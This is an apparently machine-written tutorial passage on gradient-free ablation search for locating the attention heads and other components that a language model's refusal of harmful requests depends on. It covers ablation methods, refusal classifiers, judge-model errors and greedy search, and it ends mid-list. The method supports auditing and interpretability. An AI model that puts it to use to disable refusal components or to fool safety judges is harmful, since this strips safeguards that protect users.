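# Finding the components a model's safety behaviour depends on by gradient-free ablation search

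## Components, ablations and the search problem

Gradient-free ablation search is a way to find which parts of a trained neural network a behaviour depends on. An investigator switches off some parts, runs the model on a set of test inputs, records how the behaviour changes, and uses the result to decide which combination to switch off next. The behaviour here is a safety behaviour, chiefly a language model's refusal of harmful requests. People who train or audit a model have reason to know which parts refusal depends on, because if it depends on thirty parts out of a thousand, a change that happens to damage those thirty could remove it and leave the model's other abilities in place.

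Ablation search belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace it to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who zeroed each of the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed very little. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, later automated the process of overwriting an internal value, running the model forward and comparing the output with the original. They wanted to find circuits, which are subsets of connected components that carry out a behaviour. Much of this research uses harmless test tasks, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, and searches for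 refusal components borrow its methods.

### What a search can switch off

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called the residual stream, which runs through every layer of the model. Each component reads from the stream and adds its own output back to it (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). Because components only add, an investigator can replace one component's contribution without changing what earlier components added. Later components then read a slightly different stream and respond to it, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting ablations.

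Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of those positions' value vectors. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and a linear map carries their results into the residual stream, so the layer's attention output is a sum with one term per head. Ablating a head means replacing its term. The running example will be the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads each.

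Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Neurons far outnumber heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They count each neuron once per token position, so the model has about 2.6 million neurons. A search can also treat a layer's whole MLP as one component.

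Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and add a router that sends each token to only a few of them. OLMoE, an open model of this type that appears in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), has 64 experts per layer. With experts, unlike heads and neurons, the investigator can either delete an expert's output wherever the router picks it or prevent the router from picking it, in which case another expert takes the token. The two interventions may give different results.

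The smallest unit considered here is the edge, the connection between two components. Ablating the edge from A to B changes only the input B receives from A; other components that take input from A still receive its original output. Makou and colleagues tested circuits for a copying task in five small models and found that keeping all outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

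Ablating a unit of any kind means replacing its output with a value that does not depend on the current input, such as zero or the unit's average output over many inputs. The choice of value affects the result.

### Masks, scores and two different questions

The components are numbered 1 to n. A mask m ∈ {0,1}ⁿ is a list of n zeros and ones, where mᵢ = 1 means that component i is ablated and mᵢ = 0 means that it is intact. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses the same convention, but pruning papers often use the reverse, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses before comparing results. The number of ones in m is written |m|.

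The score R(m) is the number the search tries to change. For refusal it might be the share of test prompts that the model refuses under the mask. If the intact model refuses 188 of 200 prompts, R(0) = 0.94; if it refuses 30 of them with ten heads ablated, R(m) = 0.15 for that mask. Two search problems follow:

- **Smallest necessary set:** find the mask with the fewest ones such that R(m) ≤ τ, where τ is a low threshold. The ablated components are the answer.
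- **Smallest sufficient set:** find the mask with the fewest zeros such that R(m) ≥ (1 − ε)R(0), where ε is a small tolerated loss. The intact components are the answer.

Both definitions must account for size, because otherwise the problems are trivial. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that the full model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

The two problems can have different answers even in a toy network with only two components, A and B. The table gives invented scores for two versions of such a network, whose task is to close a bracket that the text has opened.

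| Ablated | Score if either component can do the job | Score if the job takes both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With a necessity threshold of 0.10 and a sufficiency threshold of 0.90, the smallest necessary set in the either-or network is {A, B}, since the behaviour survives the loss of one component, and the smallest sufficient set is {A} or {B}. In the network that needs both components, the smallest necessary set is {A} or {B}, since ablating either one destroys the behaviour, and the smallest sufficient set is {A, B}.

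Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these two cases an OR gate and an AND gate and use them to show what tests of single components miss. Ablating A and B one at a time reveals both members of the AND gate and neither member of the OR gate. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one component at a time does the opposite. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, allowed for this by counting a component as part of a circuit if it matters once some other set of components has been removed.

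Real circuits mix AND and OR gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case in which the output is the sum of an AND gate over two components and an OR gate over two others. The smallest set that reproduces the output contains both AND components and either one of the OR components. The smallest set whose removal destroys the output contains both OR components and either one of the AND components. Each problem therefore has two equally good solutions, so a smallest set may not be unique. Makou and colleagues found something similar in trained models when repeated runs of one discovery algorithm on the same task returned structurally different circuits that did the same computation.

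*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "smallest" for a set of components. Its example is a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines its components' outputs by exclusive-or, so that two equal outputs cancel. One component outputs x₂, which is the correct answer, and two others both output x₁. The set of all three is *locally minimal*, because removing any one of them breaks the result. It is not *subset-minimal*, which requires that no group of components can be removed, because removing both components that output x₁ leaves the correct answer. A search that stops when no single removal succeeds would therefore report three components where one is enough. A *cardinally minimal* set is the smallest of all the sets that give the correct answer.

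Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one by one ends in a subset-minimal set if adding a component to a working circuit never breaks it, a condition they call monotonicity. The same condition links the two search problems, because a smallest sufficient set is then a smallest set that shares at least one member with every necessary set. In the either-or network, for example, the only necessary set is {A, B}, so {A} and {B} are each a smallest sufficient set.

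No such guarantee holds for language models. R(m) can rise as well as fall when the mask grows, because some heads work against a behaviour. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* searches for such heads, whose removal helps a model prefer the right answer over a distractor in the prompt.

### The number of masks

There are 2ⁿ masks over n components. For 1,024 heads that is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Fixing the size of the set helps less than one might hope:

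| Heads ablated, out of 1,024 | Number of masks |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 523,776 |
| 3 | about 178 million |
| 10 | about 3.3 × 10²³ |

A machine that scored a million masks per second would need about ten billion years to score every mask in the last row. Exhaustive search is still infeasible when restricted to a few layers, because choosing 32 heads from four layers of this model allows about 10³⁰ masks. Every practical method therefore tries a tiny fraction of the space and relies on some assumption about the rest, such as that the effects of separate components roughly add up. The OR gate is the standard case in which this additivity assumption fails.

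### Gradient-free search and its alternatives

A search is gradient-free if it uses only forward passes of the studied model and no backpropagation, which computes how fast an output would change with each internal value. The investigator may read anything a forward pass produces, including generated text, output probabilities and internal activations, and may overwrite activations during the pass. The restriction applies only to the studied model, so a search procedure may update parameters of its own, such as a probability of ablating each head, using a gradient estimated from the scores of masks it has tried.

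Ablation search needs no gradients, but it does need access to the model's internals. Someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies cannot switch off an attention head. Some gradient-free methods do not search over masks. For example, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) includes CD-T, which splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries both forward through the network.

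Attribution patching is the gradient-based alternative that needs the least compute. Let a be a component's normal output, a′ its replacement, and F the quantity under study, such as the log-probability of a particular next token. The exact effect of the ablation is F(a′) − F(a). Attribution patching treats F as linear around a, so it estimates the effect as the gradient of F at a, multiplied by (a′ − a). One backward pass yields the gradient for every component, so Kramár and colleagues can score all components on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. Exact measurement takes a separate forward pass for each component.

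The other main alternative is to train the mask itself. A list of zeros and ones has no useful derivative, so a continuous relaxation lets each mᵢ take values between 0 and 1 during training, with a penalty on their sum to keep the set small. A straight-through estimator keeps the entries at exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass and computes the gradient in the backward pass as if there were no rounding step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained masks of this kind to find heads that influence whether a model reports a disturbance injected into its activations. They used the masks to swap head outputs between disturbed and undisturbed runs, a technique related to ablation. Each mask selected exactly 32 heads, 3.1% of those in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and shifted the reports on validation data more than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers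 did.

One reason to search without gradients is that the outcome of interest may be a text that someone has to judge. Neither the sampled words nor the judge's verdict has a derivative with respect to a head's output. A gradient method therefore needs a differentiable stand-in, such as the probability of a typical refusal opening, and finds the components that the stand-in depends on. These may not be the components that refusal depends on, because a reply can open with an apology and then comply, or open agreeably and then decline. Zou and colleagues avoided the problem by designing a task whose answer they could read from the scores of the first output token, but refusal can't always be read that way.

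Linear estimates can also be badly wrong when the intervention is large, as switching off a component often is. Suppose the output is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and z is 6, all of it contributed by one component. The output is then 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so the linear estimate for removing the component is a drop of 0.015, while the true drop is 0.498.

Such errors occur in practice. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) favour the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, but they found only a weak correlation between the estimated and exact effects of edges (R² = 0.27). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimated and exact effects across fourteen model-task pairs. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, mostly because of nonlinear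 responses further down the network.

This objection is weaker if the aim is only to draw up a shortlist. In one of Zhang and Wang's tests, on GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the twenty heads that exact measurement ranked highest, though it ranked the seventh head 27th. Exact measurements can also correct the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) learned each component's typical error from a few prompts and cut the error in the estimated average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%.

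These repairs don't solve the problem of combinations, because they still estimate what each component does alone. Chen and colleagues argue that linear estimation starting from the intact model misses every component in an OR gate, because each component's estimated effect is near zero and so is the sum of those effects, even though removing the components together destroys the behaviour. Trained masks do better because they run the model with many components masked at once. According to the same analysis, however, they recover only part of an OR gate when the aim is to reproduce the full model's output.

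Backpropagation needs more memory than a forward-only run because it has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. A forward-only run can discard most of these values layer by layer. A machine that can run a large model may therefore not have enough memory to backpropagate through it.

Searching without gradients requires many more runs of the model. Ablating each of 1,024 heads alone on 200 prompts takes 204,800 scored prompts, before the search tries any pairs of heads. If each score depends on a 50-token reply and the model runs once per token, this first sweep takes about ten million forward passes.

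## Turning refusal into a score for a mask

Before trying the first mask, an investigator has to choose what replaces an ablated component's output, how to recognise a refusal, how to tell a lost refusal from a broken model, and which prompts to use. Each choice affects R(m) and therefore which mask the search returns.

### The value that replaces an output

Here a(x) is a component's output on prompt x, and D is a pool of reference prompts. The table lists the four usual replacements for a(x). Its last column applies them to a hypothetical attention head whose output, measured along one direction, is 7 on harmful prompts and 5 on harmless ones. Half the prompts in D are harmful.

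| Ablation | What replaces a(x) | Invented head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | the average of a(x′) over all x′ in D | 6 |
| Resample | a(x′) for one random x′ from D | 5 or 7, with equal chance |
| Optimal | the constant c with the lowest average of L(M_c(x), M(x)) over D | depends on the rest of the model |

In the last row, M(x) is the intact model's output, M_c(x) is its output with the component fixed at c, and L measures the difference between the two.

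Zero ablation is the easiest to set up because it needs no reference prompts. But the invented head never outputs 0. Its output has a constant part, which later layers have received on every prompt since training, and a varying part, which carries the information about harm, and zero ablation removes both. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before it enters each component, so deleting a large constant changes the scale of everything else in the stream. The model may then fail on all prompts and stop refusing for that reason alone.

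*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama plotted the values that single numbers in the heads' outputs take across many inputs. Most of the distributions centre on zero, but a minority centre elsewhere or have two peaks. Zero is therefore a fair replacement for most of these numbers, but a search that tries thousands of masks looking for a large drop is likely to find the exceptions, where zero is a poor replacement.

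Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but its effect depends on D. If D holds only harmful prompts, the invented head's mean is 7, so ablating it changes nothing on harmful prompts and the search misses a head that may matter. If D holds only harmless prompts, the mean is 5, and on every harmful prompt later layers receive the value that a harmless prompt would have produced.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this second effect *spoofing*, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or leave it with a combination of values that never occurred in training. The paper separates spoofing from *deletion*, the loss of the information about the prompt that the component's output carried. Only deletion shows whether the model needed the component.

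Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which deletes everything the output carried about the prompt. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, and none of those constants has a lower loss than the best one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. By their reasoning, the rest of the loss from those three methods is spoofing, so most of the loss from zero ablation for a typical component had nothing to do with the information the component carried.

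The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson judged each ranking against the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a prompt that differs from the original only in the detail under study. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation is hard to use in a gradient-free search, however. Li and Janson found the constants by backpropagating through the model, and the best constants change with the set of ablated components. Refitting them for each of ten thousand masks is impractical, and for the same reason Li and Janson did not combine the method with the edge-by-edge search of Conmy and colleagues. Optimal ablation is better suited to checking a few final masks, with both harmful and harmless prompts in D. If D contains only harmful prompts, the best constant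 may be one that keeps the model refusing.

Resampling inserts only values that the component really produces, but a value from one prompt can conflict with the rest of what the model has computed for another. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, an open language model, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, to 48% with zero ablation and to between 18% and 27% with resampling. Their resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so resampling from ordinary prompts may do less harm. Resampling also makes R(m) depend on which values are drawn, so the investigator has to average over several draws.

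Mean ablation over a mixed pool is a reasonable default for a search, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that it can push a model outside its usual range and remove variation that the model needs for other purposes. An investigator can guard against these faults by rerunning the winning mask with a different replacement. The choice of replacement sometimes makes no difference. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. With a group of heads ablated, it gave the ordinary sum every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each question.

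### How much faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

Someone who reports a sufficient set usually reports its faithfulness too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common definition:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the intact model's average score, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. If these are 0.94, 0.80 and 0.02, faithfulness is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.94 − 0.02), or about 0.85. Both m(C) and m(∅) depend on the value used to replace ablated activations. If that value is a mean over harmful prompts only, the fully ablated model gives much the same output to every prompt, and that output may well be a refusal. If so, m(∅) is close to m(M), and the ratio is meaningless because its denominator is close to zero.

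In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 for the name-completion task. They scored the circuit by the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers. The logit difference is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong name. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components (nodes) at chosen token positions. Ablating the connections between components (edges) instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when ablation was limited to those positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score.

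The faithfulness score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real data, along with a few single prompts that scored in the tens of thousands of percent. An average faithfulness near 100% can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit's logit difference is far above the full model's with others on which it is far below.

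Miller and colleagues found a similar dependence in tiny transformers that a compiler had built from a known program, which suggests that a poor circuit isn't the cause. In one of these transformers, an edge carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it in place. Three discovery algorithms that had seemed to fail on these models recovered the correct circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same ablation as the algorithms.

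*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found the same sensitivity to the ablation method in larger models. It identified circuits by replacing values with those from an altered prompt, then tested some of them under mean ablation. On a code documentation completion task, circuits in two models scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while a circuit in a third still scored 0.92.

For refusal, zero ablation tends to include components the model needs to produce any chat reply, while mean ablation over a mixed pool selects components whose output differs between prompts. Because the two methods measure different things, a low overlap between the sets they find is not evidence that either search failed.

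### Recognising a refusal

The cheapest classifier looks for stock phrases. *SLDR* (2026) prints the list it uses, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "sorry", "cannot", "it is not" or one of three other strings anywhere in the text. A correct answer to a question about whether a mushroom is edible could easily contain "it is not". In practice the larger error runs the other way, because models decline in more ways than a list can hold:

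- *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared classifiers with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Phrase matching found 56% of the refusals, and a judge model trained for the purpose found 93%.
- *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) labelled 50 replies by hand. Phrase matching found 36% of the refusals and a safety classifier found 84%.
- Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, put the recall of their own phrase matcher at 57.5%.

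The effect on the score is easy to work out. Let s be the share of refusals that the classifier recognises and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as refusals. If the true refusal rate is R, the measured rate is on average

R_obs = sR + f(1 − R).

The phrase matcher in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had s = 0.56 and f = 0.04, and the trained judge had s = 0.93 and f = 0.12. If an intact model refuses 94% of the time, its measured refusal rate would be 53% with the phrase matcher and 88% with the judge. For a model that never refuses, the measured rates would be 4% and 12%. Since 12% is above a threshold of τ = 0.10, even a perfect mask would on average fail a search that uses the judge. The corrected refusal rate is R = (R_obs − f)/(s − f).

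The correction assumes that s and f stay the same under every mask, and for phrase matching they probably do not. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated directions in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT and sorted the replies into formal refusals, deflections and neither. In one condition, formal refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 75%, deflections rose to 15%, and the remaining 10% of replies were neither. A matcher that recognises only formal refusals would have measured a drop of 25 points, more than half of it due to a change of wording. A search guided by such a matcher would favour components that control how the model phrases a refusal.

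An investigator can score refusal without generating text by measuring how likely the reply is to open with a refusal. The investigator lists tokens that commonly begin a refusal, adds up their probability p at the first position of the reply, and uses the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the score. This takes one forward pass per prompt and detects changes too small to alter the reply. If a mask lowers p from 0.98 to 0.88, the most likely opening is probably still a refusal, but the log-odds fall from 3.9 to 2.0. This makes the score useful for ranking components in an early round. It misses everything after the opening, so the investigator has to check full replies in a later round.

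A divergence between output distributions can be computed without a list of phrases or tokens. Makou and colleagues score circuits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the last position of the prompt, KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), where p and q are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to each token t. This suits a sufficient set, which is meant to reproduce the model. It is too broad for a necessary set, because it also counts changes that don't affect refusal. Suppose the intact model opens its refusals with "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and a mask swaps the two percentages. The divergence is large, at 1.76, even though the model refuses exactly as often as before.

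### Judge models and their errors

A judge model is the best available outcome measure because it reads the whole reply, provided that someone has measured its errors on the kind of text it will see. Those errors can be small on ordinary replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge and human labels agreed in 95 of 100 cases on whether a model had complied. Agreement between judges is often lower. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two models from different companies reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.65 on refusal.

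Ablated models produce unusual replies, and judges are much less accurate on unusual text. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human annotators labelled 6,642 replies from models under adversarial attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges' accuracy was close to chance. The test was hard because it included only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how judges perform in general.

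Judge errors matter more in a search, because it tries many masks and keeps the one with the best verdicts, which favours masks whose replies the judge misreads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in an attack that generates many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, the attack looked like the strongest, but it became the weakest once the success rates accounted for the judge's false alarms.

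A change of style can be enough to mislead a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies as stories without changing whether they were harmful. The share of harmful replies that one widely used judge passed as safe rose from 12% to 36%. The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave a single judge twelve versions of the same instructions. The measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for one model but varied by only 2.1 points for another. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was right, but an investigator should at least fix the wording before the search and publish it.

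Adding a second judge helps less than it seems, because both judges can miss the same harmful replies. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), one judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies, and Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, confidently missed 15 of those 30. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed about three. Some judges also refuse to give a verdict. In a pilot for *AfriGuard* (2026), up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. If the scoring software counts a missing verdict as refusal or compliance by the tested model, these failures will look like an effect of the mask.

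Much of the remaining disagreement comes from replies that are neither plain refusals nor plain answers, and rules written in advance settle how to label these. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it deflects without substance, or if it stays on topic but leaves out the specifics the user asked for. It counts a request for clarification as ambiguous. Other rules would be defensible, but a search needs the same rules for every mask, and someone needs to check the judge by hand on replies from the leading masks as well as from the intact model.

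### Telling a lost refusal from a broken model

A model that can only repeat one word does not refuse anything. If masks are scored by refusal rate alone, a search will therefore find ones that break the model, since that is easier than changing one behaviour. The table gives invented percentages for four masks, where a judge has sorted the replies to harmful prompts into refusals, coherent answers and incoherent text.

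| Mask | Refusals by phrase matching | Refusals by judge | Coherent answers | Incoherent | Harmless questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 91 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 94 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 14 | 82 | 4 | 89 |
| 3 | 8 | 86 | 13 | 1 | 90 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 52 | 39 | 58 |

Mask 1 has the lowest refusal rate by either measure, but it has broken the model. The investigator wants mask 2, because most replies become coherent answers and the model still handles harmless questions almost as well as before. Phrase matching ranks mask 2 last of the four, behind mask 3, which has turned formal refusals into polite deflections.

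Dropping the incoherent replies before computing the refusal rate only partly fixes this problem. Mask 1 leaves 6 coherent replies in every hundred, and 2 of those are refusals, so its refusal rate becomes 33% and it no longer looks attractive. But masks 2 and 4 both come out at 15%, although mask 4 makes more than a third of the replies incoherent. The last column separates them. An investigator who drops incoherent replies should report the share dropped alongside the refusal rate.

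A coherence filter can remove a large share of replies. Khan and colleagues amplified single features in a model's activations to see how refusal responded. They rejected a reply if it had fewer than five tokens, if one token occurred more than 15 times in a row, or if the unmodified model gave its tokens an average log-probability below −5. At one of the layers they tested, this filter removed about 24% of the data. The three checks take little compute and don't need a judge, but they miss fluent replies about the wrong subject, so a judge's coherence rating is a useful addition. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports this rating beside its refusal verdicts to show that an unmodified model was refusing harmful requests rather than failing to understand them.

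A search can use these measurements either by subtracting a penalty from the score for each kind of damage, or by looking for the lowest R(m) among masks that meet fixed limits, such as at least 95% of the intact model's accuracy on harmless questions and at most 5% incoherent replies. With penalties, a large enough fall in refusals can outweigh a good deal of damage, and the penalty weights are arbitrary. Limits are easier to defend and report, but they give little guidance to a search that starts far outside them. In the table, only masks 2 and 3 meet both limits, and mask 2 is selected because it has the lower refusal rate according to the judge.

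The measurement should also include refusals of harmless prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a test set from four groups of 50 prompts: harmful prompts that the intact model refuses, harmful prompts that it answers, harmless prompts that it refuses, and harmless prompts that it answers. This lets them see whether refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal of harmless ones change together or separately.

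Removing a direction derived from safety refusals made both rates fall steeply. The model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in groups where it had another reason to decline, such as missing information or an ability it lacks. Without those groups, there would have been no way to tell whether the model had lost safety refusals specifically or declining in general. The same groups of prompts would also work for a mask over heads.

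### Prompts for searching and prompts for testing

A search that compares thousands of masks on the same prompts will favour masks that do well on those prompts partly through sampling error. The reported score has to come from prompts not used in the search. If the investigator also tunes the threshold, the size of the component set or the strength of a penalty, this should be done on a third set of prompts. Rewordings of one request should all go into the same set, because otherwise the test contains near-copies of prompts used in the search. The pool D should also exclude the test prompts, since means computed on them carry information about them into the model.

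The harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones. If the harmful prompts are all about weapons and drugs and the harmless ones are about cooking and travel, a head that responds to the subject of weapons will look like one that responds to harm, and any damage a mask does to the model's answers to harmless questions about chemistry or medicine will go unnoticed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses XSTest, a public benchmark that pairs safe and unsafe prompts of matching structure. A safe prompt might be a question about how to kill an unresponsive computer process. Such pairs show whether a mask affects the response to harm or only the response to alarming words. If the two prompts also line up token by token, the harmless one can supply the replacement values for counterfactual ablation.

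Varying the wording of the harmful prompts also matters, because a mask found on one wording may pick out components that respond to that wording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tested five models on the same requests in five forms and found that one standard wording understates how much safety behaviour varies.

Judge error also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit content such as violence. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions changed the harmful rate by 39.6 points for copyright requests and not at all for harassment. The same mask can therefore get different refusal rates in two searches that use different mixtures of subjects, and a breakdown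 by subject shows this.

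## Single-component sweeps and greedy search

Once an investigator can score a mask, the simplest search is a sweep, which ablates each component alone, ranks the components by how far the score falls, and takes the top few. Greedy search builds a set one component at a time, testing each candidate together with the components already in the set.

### Ablating one component at a time

Let eᵢ be the mask that ablates only component i. The separate effect of that component is

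Δᵢ = R(0) − R(eᵢ),

and the sweep returns the k components with the largest Δᵢ. For 1,024 heads this takes 1,025 masks, including the intact model. No mask depends on the result of another, so the runs can all happen at the same time on different machines.

The top k components are a good set only if their individual effects roughly add up. Suppose three heads form a chain, each using the previous one's output, and ablating any one of them lowers the refusal rate from 0.94 to 0.30. All three will top the ranking with an effect of 0.64, yet ablating all three lowers the rate no further than ablating one, so three of the k places go to a single chain. The sweep can also underrate components that matter, because ablating only one member of an either-or pair has no effect, and backup components make up for an ablated one.

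The investigator can partly check for both errors with one extra mask, by ablating the whole top-k set and comparing the drop with the sum of the separate effects. A much smaller drop suggests chains, and a much larger one suggests components that can substitute for each other. The comparison stops working once the sum exceeds R(0), because no drop can be larger than R(0).

A ranking can also fail when the aim is to find a sufficient set of components. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads pairs of numbers and writes a formula to fit them. They ranked the roughly 120 components of its encoder by how much each one separately affected the choice of an operator, such as sine. Then they ablated all the components and restored them in ranked order. For sine, restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model met the accuracy threshold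 only when almost all were restored. The ranking measured each component's effect with all the others intact, which is a poor guide to its effect when most of the others are ablated. But even the best circuits in this network contained 40% to 78% of its components, so a ranking may work better for behaviours that depend on fewer.

### Forward selection and backward elimination

Forward selection looks for a small necessary set:

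1. Start with the intact model and an empty set S.
2. For every component outside S, ablate it together with all of S and score the result.
3. Add to S the component that gave the lowest score.
4. Stop if that score is at or below τ, or if S has reached its maximum size. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The first round is a sweep, and each later round repeats the sweep with the earlier choices ablated. This solves the chain problem, because once one of the chain's heads is in S, ablating the other two has no further effect and other heads rank above them. It also makes the second member of an either-or pair easy to find, if the search has already selected the first.

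Greedily selecting k of n components requires testing kn − k(k − 1)/2 masks. For 10 of 1,024 heads, that is 10,195 masks, or about a million generated replies with 100 prompts per mask. Keeping only the 100 best heads after the first round cuts the total to 1,879 masks, but discards every head that has an effect only when ablated together with others.

Backward elimination looks for a small sufficient set:

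1. Start with the intact model and a set C that contains every component.
2. For every component in C, ablate it together with everything already discarded and score the result.
3. Find the component whose ablation leaves the highest score.
4. If that score is at least (1 − ε)R(0), discard the component and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and return C.

Both procedures start from the intact model and ablate progressively more of it. At each step, forward selection adds the most damaging ablation, while backward elimination adds the least damaging. Backward elimination requires far more computation when the final set is small. Going from 1,024 heads down to 10 takes 524,745 masks, or more than 52 million replies. The usual shortcut is to test each component once, in a fixed order, and leave it ablated if the score barely falls. This takes only 1,024 masks, but the result depends on the order.

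The k components that forward selection picks are guaranteed to produce at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest drop that any k components could produce, if two conditions hold. Ablating more components must never raise the score, and the extra drop from ablating a component must never grow as S grows. In a language model, heads that work against refusal break the first condition and either-or pairs break the second.

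### Edge-by-edge search with ACDC

The best-known greedy search in interpretability is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the main algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is a one-pass backward elimination over edges instead of whole components. Each test prompt needs a corrupted partner, a similar prompt on which the model has no reason to show the behaviour. With θ as the threshold, the algorithm runs as follows:

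1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Start with all edges intact and list the components in order from the output back to the input.
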